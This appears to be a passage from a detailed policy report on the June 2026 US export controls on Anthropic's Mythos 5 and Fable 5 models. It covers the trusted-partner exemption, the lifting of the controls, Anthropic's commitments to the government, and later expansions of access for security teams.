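The allies wanted an exemption, and diplomats described a scheme to let a limited number of "trusted partners" outside the United States use the most advanced American models, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026) reports that several delegations raised wider access with US officials, mainly with Lutnick on the sidelines of the opening dinner, and that one diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies. On the last day, French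 President Emmanuel Macron met Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The National (2026) reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the leaders and executives at lunch that sharing the models was in the "mutual interest" of both sides, partly because their financial systems are connected.

The summit ended without an agreement on access. In their joint statement, the leaders promised closer coordination and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier AI could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Macron said he expected progress, but the list of trusted partners that Lutnick approved nine days later included only American organisations.

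### NSPM-11 and the power to cut off a model

A week before the order, Trump had signed a memorandum intended to protect the United States from losing access to AI in much the same way. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies to make sure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which US forces depend. They must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year.

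Some policy experts read the memorandum as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the June order then made Anthropic cut off allied governments, which Trump had just said no vendor should be able to do to American forces. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, saw another inconsistency in the administration loosening controls on sales of advanced chips to China while blocking close allies from Anthropic's models.

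The order did not violate the NSPM-11 memorandum, which protects American forces and does not mention foreign customers. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) also describes the memorandum's rule as a ban on disabling systems "without prior approval", and the government had little basis for objecting to a shutdown it had caused. But the order was awkward for the government too. Anthropic removed Mythos 5 from everyone, and Lutnick's list of 26 June included government agencies, so some of them had apparently gone two weeks without the newest model. Any that had Mythos Preview may have kept it, and a military operation is unlikely to have depended on a model released that Tuesday.

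The memorandum also supports the Europeans' argument. In it, Trump complained that earlier administrations had allowed "dangerous dependencies on single vendors", and told agencies to buy models from several companies. A hospital in Lyon has the same reasons to worry, but a similar contract clause would protect it much less, because Anthropic would have to obey an American export order even if it had promised never to switch off the model.

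European researchers disagreed about what to do. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin thought Europe must develop and run its own capable models, and Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", a joint European investment on the scale of the aircraft maker. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe had no chance of matching Mythos or Fable. He preferred to secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres. His proposal depends on backing those contracts with credible trade threats, which would give Washington itself a reason not to cut Europe off.

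Cost may decide where most companies run their AI work. In a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute, 46% of British organisations said geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in their home market, but 43% said cost and performance still mattered more than sovereignty.

### Whether customers moved to other models

Many commentators predicted that the order would drive customers to Chinese models or to open-weight ones, which users can download and run on their own machines, where nobody can switch them off remotely.

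Several developers used the shutdown to promote this idea. Graylin and Rosenwasser point to the Chinese company Z.ai, which marketed its open-weight model GLM-5.2 as available across borders, and to Rio de Janeiro's city government, which published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Japan's Sakana advertised Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers to use open-weight models. Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this timing was a coincidence. The order may have affected when the developers announced their models and how they advertised them, but it can't be why they built them, because training a large model takes more than a few days.

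The most detailed figures come from OpenRouter, a service that software developers use to access many companies' models. *Quantitative Analysis* tracked each company's weekly share of its traffic.

| Company | Week before Fable's launch (2–8 June) | Launch week (9–15 June) | Last full week of the shutdown (23–29 June) | Change from first to last, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% | −1.5 |
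| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 6.7% | +6.7 |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 22.1% | −6.8 |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% | +1.1 |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% | −3.2 |

The blog concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost. However, it measures that loss from the week of Fable's launch, when curiosity about the new model would have raised Anthropic's traffic. Compared with the week before the launch, Anthropic's share fell by only 1.5 percentage points, and Anthropic's traffic rose by about a fifth because OpenRouter as a whole was growing. GLM-5.2 was also new and cost about a tenth as much as Fable 5, so it would probably have gained users even without the order. DeepSeek, which is Chinese, lost a larger fraction of its share than Anthropic did.

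The move towards Chinese models began well before June. They had accounted for at least 30% of business traffic on OpenRouter every week since 8 February, compared with 4.5% in the first half of 2025, according to CNBC figures reported by Park. Price is an obvious reason, since DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million input tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs $5.

Ramp found little sign of a switch among American businesses. In July, 6.1% of those using AI paid for platforms that offer open-weight and some Chinese models, up 0.2 percentage points from June, and companies buying AI for the first time still chose American suppliers. But Ramp's figures exclude foreign customers, who had the most reason to leave. Anthropic said before the end of June that its revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown more than ninefold in a year. It does not appear to have published a later regional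 figure that would show whether the order slowed that growth.

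## The terms of the 26 June approval for trusted partners

While its customers looked for substitutes, Anthropic negotiated with the administration to get both models back. After two weeks it got Mythos 5 back, but only for organisations on a list Lutnick had approved.

### The talks from 13 to 26 June

The first calls took place on Saturday 13 June. Lutnick and Cairncross spoke for the government, and Brown and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, spoke for the company. Quartz (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Trump had personally authorised the controls and put Lutnick in charge of the government's side. Anthropic also sent three senior technical people to Washington to meet the government's security researchers: Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher; Logan Graham, who leads the team that evaluates the models' risks; and Dave Orr, the head of safeguards.

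Anthropic's statement on the night of the order had called the dispute "a misunderstanding". Specialists seemed the right people to clear that up. The company wanted both models back as soon as possible. It also wanted Congress to set a process for blocking unsafe models, so that the next dispute would not be settled by letter.

The government wanted assurances that the models could not be used to harm the United States, according to the Reuters report in Dawn. AFP's *No breakthrough in Anthropic talks with Trump administration* (2026) reports that Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, but a person close to the talks said the two sides were not yet discussing an end to the restrictions.

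Officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once the company had dealt with their security concerns, people familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz. A US official told Axios that the company's engineers came to Washington to prove that they had already resolved everything and were only fine-tuning further changes. CAISI and the NSA disagreed and asked for more.

By Thursday 18 June the talks also covered Anthropic's future conduct. According to a news flash from GMT8 Press (2026), the company's executives gave Lutnick a proposal promising to work more closely with the White House and to deal with security risks faster. A source said the talks were going smoothly but had produced no timetable for the longer-term reforms. The Miami Herald (2026), citing Politico, reports that work on a joint framework for assessing AI security risks began the same day. These reports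 are thin, but they are probably right in outline, since Lutnick's letter eight days later contained a similar promise.

The talks took two weeks, which is fast for a government negotiation. One source told Axios that the government held scores of meetings and involved far more agencies than a single technical problem would normally need. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and Sam Corcos, the Treasury's chief information officer, took part in the technical discussions. Agency heads approved the changes one by one.

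Lutnick addressed his first letter to Amodei and his second to Brown. Nobody has publicly explained the change. The simplest explanation is that Brown had been dealing with Lutnick since the first weekend, and that by the end the talks were mostly about how the models behaved in tests, which Brown could discuss in detail. The Next Web's *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group* (2026) contrasts Brown's role with the spring, when Amodei went to the White House himself. Brown also had the advantage that officials had spent 12 June trying to persuade Amodei, not him.

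The relationship lasted at least until 2 September, when Brown was with Lutnick at a G20 meeting of innovation ministers. A journalist there asked Lutnick whether he trusted Amodei. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that he replied, "We trust Anthropic," and added, "They've done what we asked."

### The finding that safeguards were in place

The Commerce Department does not appear to have published the 26 June letter, but several news organisations obtained copies, and the passages they quote agree with one another.

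Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had worked with the government to "address risks associated with the Covered Models", meaning Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and that this work had "yielded significant progress". He had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, Semafor reported.

The quoted passages don't identify the safeguards. They are unlikely to be the classifiers that Anthropic had been repairing, because those protect Fable 5, and Anthropic launched Mythos 5 without Fable's cyber safeguards. Axios mentions that Mythos 5 has guardrails against cyberattacks and biological terrorism, but its users were supposed to be able to do security work that Fable 5 refuses.

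Lutnick may therefore have been thinking mainly about who would use the model. A government that knows every organisation with access can worry less about what the model will do when asked. That would explain why Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, the model that Amazon's researchers had jailbroken, even though Fable 5 has much stronger protections. This order is harder to explain if the officials' main concern was the jailbreak.

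### The end of the licence requirement for listed organisations

The next clause did the practical work. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic would no longer need a licence to "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" Mythos 5 to three groups:

- the entities named in Annex A, a list attached to the letter
- those entities' "foreign national employees"
- Anthropic's own foreign national employees

A reexport sends an item from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its user or use within a foreign country. The clause also covered deemed exports, which mattered most to American companies with foreign staff in the United States. The terms lifted every kind of licence requirement that the June order had imposed on Mythos 5, but only for those three groups.

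Lutnick removed Anthropic's need for an export licence instead of granting one, which left the company with less paperwork. An export licence normally has an expiry date and often carries conditions, such as limits on what the buyer may do with the item. The quoted text has no expiry date or conditions, though the full letter may include them.

### Anthropic's commitment

Lutnick also wrote that Anthropic had "committed to work with" officials on "protocols and standards and releases" for the Covered Models. He did not elaborate, according to Axios, and the phrase could describe anything from regular meetings to a government veto over releases.

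As quoted, the commitment to develop standards and protocols concerns releases of two models that Anthropic had already launched. Some summaries describe it more broadly. GovConWire's *Anthropic Restores Mythos 5 Access for Select US Organizations After Government Approval* (2026), for example, applies it to future AI model releases. In the quoted wording, "releases" could mean letting more customers use the two models, which Anthropic was already asking for.

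Anthropic did not mention any commitment in its statements that day. It said it would "continue to work with the government" to expand access to Mythos 5 and bring back Fable 5. People familiar with the talks told Axios, as well as Wingrove and Metz, that Anthropic was also discussing a more formal policy for future cases, so the company may well have promised more than appears in the letter. But the only public evidence of a binding commitment is Lutnick's sentence, and a promise to "work with" someone would be difficult to enforce.

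### The right to change his mind

Lutnick reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements" on both models "should circumstances change", and to change the list of organisations "at any time". All other requirements would "remain in effect until further notice", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026).

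Lutnick could use the first power only if circumstances had changed, but this was a weak condition because he would decide whether they had. The reports mention no condition on the second power. They also mention no notice period, duty to give reasons or appeal for an organisation that he removed.

A bank that rebuilt its security checks around Mythos 5 in July could therefore have lost access to the model at any time, as everyone had on 12 June. This risk was more serious for companies that wanted to make the model a permanent part of their defences than for those that used it only to search their code for flaws, because the second group would keep whatever they had already found.

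Anthropic had a different reason to be careful, because the "Covered Models" included Fable 5, its main consumer product. Lutnick could tighten or loosen the controls on Fable 5 while the company was still negotiating for its return. He had imposed the original controls without warning, so he did not need the reserved powers to do this, but writing them down made it harder for Anthropic or its partners to argue later that they had relied on the approval.

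### What the letter left out

Lutnick did not ease the restrictions on Fable 5. The permission in his letter does not mention the model, but the letter's term "Covered Models" includes it. Several reports nonetheless describe the letter as not mentioning Fable. According to Axios, the Pentagon and the NSA had still not cleared Fable 5 on 27 June, though other agencies had judged it safe to return.

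The letter's approval did not cover organisations outside Annex A. This excluded every foreign partner in Project Glasswing, including some that Anthropic had added that month to protect power, water and communications systems. Chatham House noted that the trusted companies and agencies were "unsurprisingly" all from the United States.

Less is known about how organisations got onto the list. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that the Trump administration did not reveal how it would vet organisations or its criteria for choosing them. It is also unclear who drew up the list. Anthropic called it the "approved set of providers", which suggests that the company proposed names and officials accepted or rejected them, as they reportedly had with an earlier list for Mythos Preview. But officials could also have added names. The executive order of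 2 June also refers to "trusted partners", under a separate voluntary scheme, but nobody has reported that Lutnick used the same test.

On 3 August, five Democratic senators were still asking Lutnick and five other officials for the criteria for "imposing, narrowing, or lifting restrictions", and for the procedure by which an affected company could present evidence or appeal. Their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) also complained that the department and Anthropic had negotiated the settlement "outside of public view". One of the senators, Mark Warner, had spoken to the NSA's director about Mythos, yet apparently even he did not know the rules.

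Lutnick's June order had cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. By 26 June his department had evaluated the "diversion risks", according to Axios, but the quoted text does not describe what officials examined. They could have looked at the organisations' ownership, foreign subsidiaries, staff nationalities or account security, and each of these would have produced a different list of approved partners.

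After the dispute over the South Korean telecoms company, an American-only list let officials avoid judging foreign organisations one by one, so it was quick to draw up. But nationality was a crude test of risk, since a Japanese water company with 20 carefully screened users may be less likely to let the model be diverted than an American conglomerate with offices in 60 countries.

### What is known about Annex A

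Neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department appears to have published Annex A. Semafor, Axios, Bloomberg, NPR and the Washington Examiner all saw the letter, but their reports do not name any organisation listed in the annex. Some may have seen the letter without it.

The approval covered more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor, whose estimate is the best available. A source gave Reuters a similar number and said that many were Fortune 500 companies, according to Fatimah. GigaLaw's *Trump Administration Lifts Some Limits on Anthropic's AI Models*, a summary of the Wall Street Journal's report, gives the figure as "dozens of companies and partners". In NPR's *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic’s most advanced AI model*, Ruwitch described "a small list of American companies".

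These descriptions probably refer to the same list. A hundred can be described as "dozens", and whether it is small depends on the comparison. The list was at least half the size of the Glasswing programme, through which about 200 organisations had Mythos in early June, but tiny compared with the public that had lost access to Fable 5.

Anthropic told reporters that Mythos 5 could go to "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", and wrote on X of "US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure". Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026) pointed out that the X post didn't say how many organizations. Neither description mentions government agencies or suggests that the list includes many Fortune 500 companies, though big banks, telephone companies and cloud providers do run critical infrastructure.

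Anthropic had reasons to describe the list modestly: it was still asking for wider access, and calling the partners "a small group" emphasized how much the government had yet to allow. The company also said it was "pleased to see this progress". Commerce stressed its speed. Its spokesman, Benno Kass, said officials had worked "diligently" for "just two weeks" to protect both American leadership in AI and national security. He did not explain how they had chosen the partners.

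Anthropic spoke of "restoring" access, which suggests that most of the listed organisations, and probably the agencies too, were existing Glasswing partners. Nextgov/FCW, cited by GovConWire, reported that parts of the NSA had lost Mythos 5 because of the order, and a US official said the agency's access came through Glasswing. If these accounts are correct, the NSA was assessing Anthropic's fixes while some of its own staff were waiting to regain access to the model.

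### An Indian engineer at a listed bank

To see the letter's effect, suppose an Indian citizen on a temporary visa works as a security engineer in New York for an American bank listed in Annex A. The most likely such bank is JPMorganChase. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* says it was the only bank among Glasswing's named launch partners, but no report confirms that it was on the list.

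Before 26 June Anthropic needed a licence to let the engineer use Mythos 5, but afterwards it did not, because the clause covers a listed entity's foreign national employees. The quoted text doesn't distinguish between foreign nationalities, so a Chinese or Russian colleague would have qualified too. That is surprising, because the controls the letter relaxed were meant to keep the models from Chinese and Russian military intelligence. The ordinary export rules would still have stopped Anthropic from knowingly supplying a Chinese intelligence officer, but under the letter the bank seems to have been left to decide which of its staff to trust.

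The answer is less clear if he is a contractor, because the quoted clause does not mention contractors. Large banks hire outside firms for much of their software work, and on an ordinary reading, someone employed by an Indian outsourcing company is not the bank's employee.

It is also unclear what would happen if he moved to Bengaluru. The clause covers exports as well as deemed exports, so his location alone should not matter. But banks often run their Indian offices through separate companies, and the reports do not reveal whether Annex A lists whole corporate groups or only individual companies.

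### An unlisted American hospital

A hospital in Ohio that was not in Annex A could not get Mythos 5 in practice, but the legal reason for this is weaker than most reports imply. Axios reported when Lutnick imposed the June order that it applied to locations outside the United States and to foreign persons inside the country. An American hospital is neither, so Anthropic could apparently have given Mythos 5 to the hospital's American employees without a licence, even before 26 June.

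The hospital would have had to make sure that no foreign person used the model. That would have been hard across the whole staff, since American hospitals employ many foreign doctors and nurses, but the members of a five-person security team could probably have shown passports or green cards. The quoted text does not rule out limiting use to such a team.

Axios nevertheless described the controls as still in place for every organisation the administration had not explicitly approved, and Anthropic restored access only for the approved ones. The company had little reason to test whether the controls still applied to the others. That would have meant bypassing a list Lutnick had just signed, for a few customers, while it still needed his agreement on Fable 5.

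It is also not publicly known how the hospital could have asked to join the list. Anthropic added health care, among other industries, to Glasswing on 2 June because its first group of partners had included too little of it, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic scales Claude Mythos to critical infrastructure in 15 countries*. A hospital that joined in that expansion may have kept access to the older Mythos Preview. The Next Web reported that Cisco, the network equipment maker, and Dragos, an industrial security firm, confirmed they had kept theirs.

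Even a hospital without access to Mythos would have got some of the benefit, because hospitals mostly run software that other companies write. Cisco's head of security told Ruwitch that Mythos had scanned 1.8 billion lines of code in eight weeks, which he thought would otherwise have taken more than eight years. A hospital that uses Cisco's equipment gets the resulting repairs, but it gets no such help with the parts of its network that it built or configured itself.

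### A British bank in Glasswing

Anthropic still needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a British bank in London, because the bank is a foreign person in a foreign country and every organisation on the list was American. Assigning the work to an American employee in London would not have removed this requirement, because the June order also covered anything sent abroad. If the bank already had Mythos Preview, it may have kept it, but the reports do not establish which foreign partners did.

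A British government adviser on AI told Reuters in July that very few banks in Britain had access to Mythos, and that these were mainly the British arms of American lenders. The head of one of Britain's largest banks said that the big domestic lenders still had no date for getting it.

It is less clear whether the clause covers the British arm of a listed American bank. If the London office is a branch, it is legally part of the American company, and the clause would seem to cover it. If it is a subsidiary incorporated in Britain, it is a separate company and a foreign person, and it would probably have needed its own entry in Annex A. The London offices of two listed American banks could therefore have had different access to Mythos 5 because of their legal structure.

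### A foreign researcher at Anthropic

A French researcher at Anthropic's San Francisco office regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, under the clause on Anthropic's foreign national employees. As in the case of the bank's engineer, the quoted text refers to employees and does not mention contractors or visiting academics.

She did not regain access to Fable 5. Mayer Brown confirms that the letter did not address any exemptions from the licence requirement for Fable. Lutnick had therefore cleared her to use the version with fewer safeguards but not the one Anthropic had built for the general public. If her job was to repair Fable's classifiers, she still needed a licence to test them on the finished product.

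Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, so if she opened the file that contains them, she would be handling both Mythos 5, which she was allowed to do, and Fable 5, which she was not. Lutnick had written separate rules for the two models, and it is unclear from the reported text which rule applied to the shared weights. Officials would have been very unlikely to prosecute her, since they were pressing Anthropic to finish the repairs.

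## The end of the controls on 30 June and access to Mythos since

Lutnick wrote to Brown again on Tuesday 30 June, four days after approving the list of trusted partners, and withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The foreign organisations in Project Glasswing still had to wait for Mythos 5, although Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give it to them.

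### From partial approval to withdrawal

On 27 June the Pentagon and the NSA had still not cleared Fable 5. Lutnick could probably have ended the controls without them, since he had imposed them without a formal interagency review, but he seems to have waited until the other agencies agreed, which is how a US official described the process to Axios. In an X post quoted by Fox Business, Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks examining and approving Fable 5 with Anthropic's help, partly to "ensure alignment across the U.S. Government". He more likely meant that the agencies now agreed with one another than that the model was aligned with American interests, which is how Bove (2026) read the phrase in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

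Neither side has said what persuaded the last agencies. Anthropic credits a new classifier but doesn't say when it finished the classifier, so the last four days may have been spent on engineering, testing or collecting signatures.

The letter withdrew the controls of 12 June, and Anthropic no longer needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer either model, or to release it to a foreign person in the United States. Annex A, which listed exceptions to the licence requirement, therefore lost its legal purpose. Anthropic's foreign employees, who for four days had been allowed to use Mythos 5 but not the safer Fable 5, could now use both.

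Lutnick's stated reason was that BIS had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. He did not explain how those risks had fallen in 18 days. The new classifier made Fable 5 less useful to a foreign spy, but it did not change Mythos 5.

The letter also listed three commitments by Anthropic, according to Spencer Fane:

- to look for security risks and deal with them before others raise them
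- to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing current and future models
- to tell the government about malicious activity

The letter of 26 June, as quoted in the press, had mentioned only the second of these, and only for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Lutnick now extended it to models that Anthropic had not yet built. He also kept the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The condition about Anthropic's commitments was new. Spencer Fane points out that the new letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and promises Anthropic no notice, hearing or appeal.

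### Anthropic's four undertakings

Anthropic published its own list the same day. The company said the list combined existing work with new proposals but did not mark which was which. The list's wording and the company's earlier dealings with the government make it possible to separate the two roughly.

| Undertaking | What continued | What was new or larger |
|---|---|---|
| Early government access and testing | Officials had tested Anthropic's models before release for nearly two years | "Expanded" access to the safeguards as well as the models, with Anthropic staff assigned to help the testers |
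| Rapid sharing of findings about jailbreaks and misuse | Anthropic does not say how much it already shared | Joining a clearinghouse for software flaws that the president's order of 2 June had set up. Anthropic also promised advance copies of its reports on attackers, and new safeguards for the government to test |
| Joint research | Some joint work on AI security | Dedicated teams and a "significant" amount of computing power |
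| A common industry standard | Anthropic was already drafting a jailbreak severity scale with other companies | Contributing tests and tools that the government could use on any developer's models |

None of the four promises is binding on its face. Anthropic gave no deadlines, staff numbers or amounts of computing power, and it described the industry standard as voluntary. It promised early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, but apparently it will decide which models qualify.

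The second undertaking has a similar gap. Anthropic promised to notify officials of "significant" jailbreaks, but it considered Amazon's finding minor, so the promise, read literally, might not have required it to report the jailbreak that led to the order. Anthropic would probably report a similar finding today, if only because it lost 18 days of sales after the last one. But the undertaking works as intended only if the company and the government agree on what counts as significant, which they did not in June.

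Lutnick's three commitments partly overlap with Anthropic's four. His list, as reported, doesn't mention staff or computing power for research, so Anthropic could presumably cut its research budget without breaching the letter. A failure to report malicious activity, however, could bring the controls back. According to Spencer Fane, the specific terms of the commitments remain undisclosed. Lutnick may be unable to enforce them in court, but he has taken the models offline before and can threaten to do so again.

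### Fable 5 for everyone, Mythos 5 by permission

Fable 5 returned on 1 July on Anthropic's own services, including its website, coding tool and developer platform. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer. Until 7 July, subscribers on most paid plans could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5. After that, they had to buy credits to use it.

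Mythos 5 was available only to the American organisations that Lutnick had approved on 26 June. Anthropic said it was continuing to "coordinate with the government" on access for the other Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad. Only Fable 5 was available to its users as before, although Bove wrote that both models were available again to "their respective users" and that the previous status quo had returned.

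The legal change did little at first, as the British bank in the earlier example shows. Anthropic needed a licence to send Mythos 5 to London on 29 June and no longer needed one on 1 July, but the bank was no better off. It also had no formal refusal to contest, because its access now depended on talks between Anthropic and American officials.

Anthropic's own caution explains part of this. The company had restricted Mythos models since April and would not have released Mythos 5 to the public in July under any government. It said in its 2 June announcement that, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards good enough for a general release. But caution doesn't explain the delay for organisations that Anthropic had already vetted and wanted to supply. Some of them may not have received Mythos 5 in the three days before the shutdown, since Anthropic says only a "small number" of partners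 did. Even so, the company had planned in early June to expand Glasswing overseas, and by July it was discussing with officials whether it could.

This influence existed before the export controls, as the dispute over the South Korean telecoms company had shown. After June, the risk to Anthropic of refusing was obvious. Bove notes that open hostility with the administration, or the risk of another shutdown, could have hindered the company's planned stock market listing. A company in that position may ask for permission it doesn't legally need.

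Nobody has published a request from US officials to withhold Mythos 5 from a particular foreign partner after 30 June, and Anthropic describes the arrangement as cooperation. Not every delay, therefore, should be attributed to an instruction from Washington.

### Why the government changed course

Officials seem to have meant the controls to be temporary, so withdrawing them was not a sudden reversal. The day after the order, Sacks said the model could return once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak, and that is roughly what happened with Fable 5.

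The repair to Fable 5's classifiers fits the timing of that model's return well, but it gave Lutnick no technical reason to withdraw the remaining controls on Mythos 5.

The talks took two and a half weeks because the government ran its own tests. If officials had only wanted a gesture from Anthropic, they could have accepted its first repair. The evidence that CAISI and the NSA rejected that repair comes mainly from one unnamed official, who had an interest in making the process look rigorous. Neither the government nor Anthropic has released results that would show whether the second repair was much better than the first or mainly gave hesitant agencies something they could approve.

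The government also faced a lot of pressure to end the controls. Allies complained at the G7 summit, security experts signed an open letter, an Anthropic customer sued, and members of Congress asked Lutnick on 18 June to explain the order. According to Axios, Lutnick and Bessent both stood beside Trump at the summit, so the allies' complaints reached officials who could act on them.

But the way the controls ended doesn't look like a concession to allies. They had asked for access to the most advanced models, but the first list Lutnick approved included no foreign organisations. When he withdrew the controls, foreigners got Fable 5 back, while most of Glasswing's foreign partners apparently still lacked Mythos 5. The administration also kept restricting powerful models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI was still limiting GPT-5.6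 to vetted partners at the government's request. The same day, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Pressure may have made officials hurry, but there is little sign that it changed their minds about the danger.

The commitments in Lutnick's letter show that there was some kind of bargain. A US official told Axios that Anthropic "eventually understood" it had to be on the same side as the government. Spencer Fane sees the choice of Brown as the recipient as a sign that the two sides had bypassed Amodei, whom the administration disliked, in their negotiations. It is harder to show that the bargain went beyond AI security. A broader settlement would probably have ended the Pentagon dispute too, but Chatham House noted on 2 July that the two sides were still fighting it in court.

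The most likely explanation is that officials wanted test evidence that Anthropic had fixed Fable 5 and a promise that it would behave differently next time, and they had both by 30 June. This would also explain why they were willing to drop the formal controls on Mythos 5. Anthropic had agreed to work with them on releases, so they could influence who got the model without making the company apply for licences.

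### The European Union's wait

The best documented wait for Mythos 5 was that of the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The EU seems to have had only an offer of access. The European Commission said on 1 July that Anthropic's invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Chatham House, however, assumed on 2 July that the EU would now regain access it had lost in June.

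ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, for defensive use only. By then Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1, which the agency did not receive. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA waited more than three months after Anthropic's agreement in principle in June. OpenAI gave ENISA GPT-6 Astra within about a week of releasing it on 3 September.

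The export controls account for less than three weeks of the delay. Techzine, citing Bloomberg, reports that the talks began in late May and that the parties spent months arguing over what kind of access ENISA would have. American wishes may have been behind some of the dispute, but Anthropic had its own reasons to negotiate carefully over a model with few cyber safeguards.

European politicians had also tried to apply pressure. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for ENISA to get access to the new AI hacking tools. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. On 2 August the EU gained the power to enforce its rules for the riskiest general-purpose AI models, and the Commission announced that it would ask for access to them where it had to. It is unclear whether the politicians' pressure or the new powers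 had any effect on ENISA's talks with Anthropic.

### Wider access from August

Anthropic then let more customers benefit from Mythos 5 without using it directly. From 21 August, businesses on its Enterprise plan could have Mythos 5 scan their code through its Claude Security product. The customer chooses the code, and the product returns a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access because the customer cannot ask the model for an exploit. The company also began working with security firms to build Mythos 5 into their products in a similar way.

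This eased the problem of deciding whom to trust, at least for routine defence. A hospital with an Enterprise plan could now have Mythos 5 check code it owned, even if it could not join Glasswing. The announcement mentions no nationality requirement for the scans. But Anthropic said it was still expanding direct access through Glasswing "in collaboration with our partners in the U.S. Government" and concentrating on operators of critical infrastructure with strict security controls.

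On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had given vetted security teams looser safeguards on weaker Claude models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that all three tiers of the merged program include Mythos 5.1 and future models. The table follows *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal.

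| Tier | Who can join | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, maintainers of open-source software, and researchers who have reported flaws before | Respond to attacks, analyse malware and similar defensive work |
| Red Team | Organisations only | The same, plus authorised attempts to break into systems |
| Specialized | A small group of organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks | Work with the fewest restrictions |

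Anthropic and the US government jointly vet members of the Specialized tier, and existing Glasswing members move into it. Reuters mentions no government role in the other two tiers. So the government seems to have stopped requiring its approval for every organisation with direct access to a Mythos model, while keeping a role in choosing those that get the most permissive version. It is unclear who decides if Anthropic and the government disagree about an applicant.

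The new scheme was potentially a large improvement for foreign partners. Reuters mentions no nationality requirement, and as far as its report shows, a British bank could apply to the Defense tier without approval from Washington. However, Anthropic does not appear to have published how many foreign organisations have joined, or when Glasswing's original foreign partners regained access to Mythos 5. The policy looks more open than it did in July, but without that information outsiders cannot tell how much foreign access has widened in practice.

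Anthropic defended the expansion partly by citing the vulnerabilities already found. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of these have so far been rated high or critical. The 129,000 figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. The survey period includes the shutdown, so the total can't measure how much the lost weeks harmed defenders.

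### Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, alongside a public version called Fable 5.2. Cybersecurity teams apply for Mythos 5.2 through the Cyber Verification Program, and biomedical researchers apply through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than Mythos 5 cost in June.

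The 30-day data retention rule still applies by default, but Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* makes an exception for eligible security customers who already have an agreement that the company will store none of their data. They can keep that agreement until Anthropic's newer safeguards are ready. Those safeguards leave the data on the customer's own systems.

The same page shows that Anthropic was widening access while its models became better at hacking. Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known vulnerabilities, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. If the June order had rested only on the model's capabilities, officials would have had more reason to object in November, but they apparently did not. Anthropic's vetting, its safeguards and its relationship with the government had all changed since June, and any of these changes could explain why.

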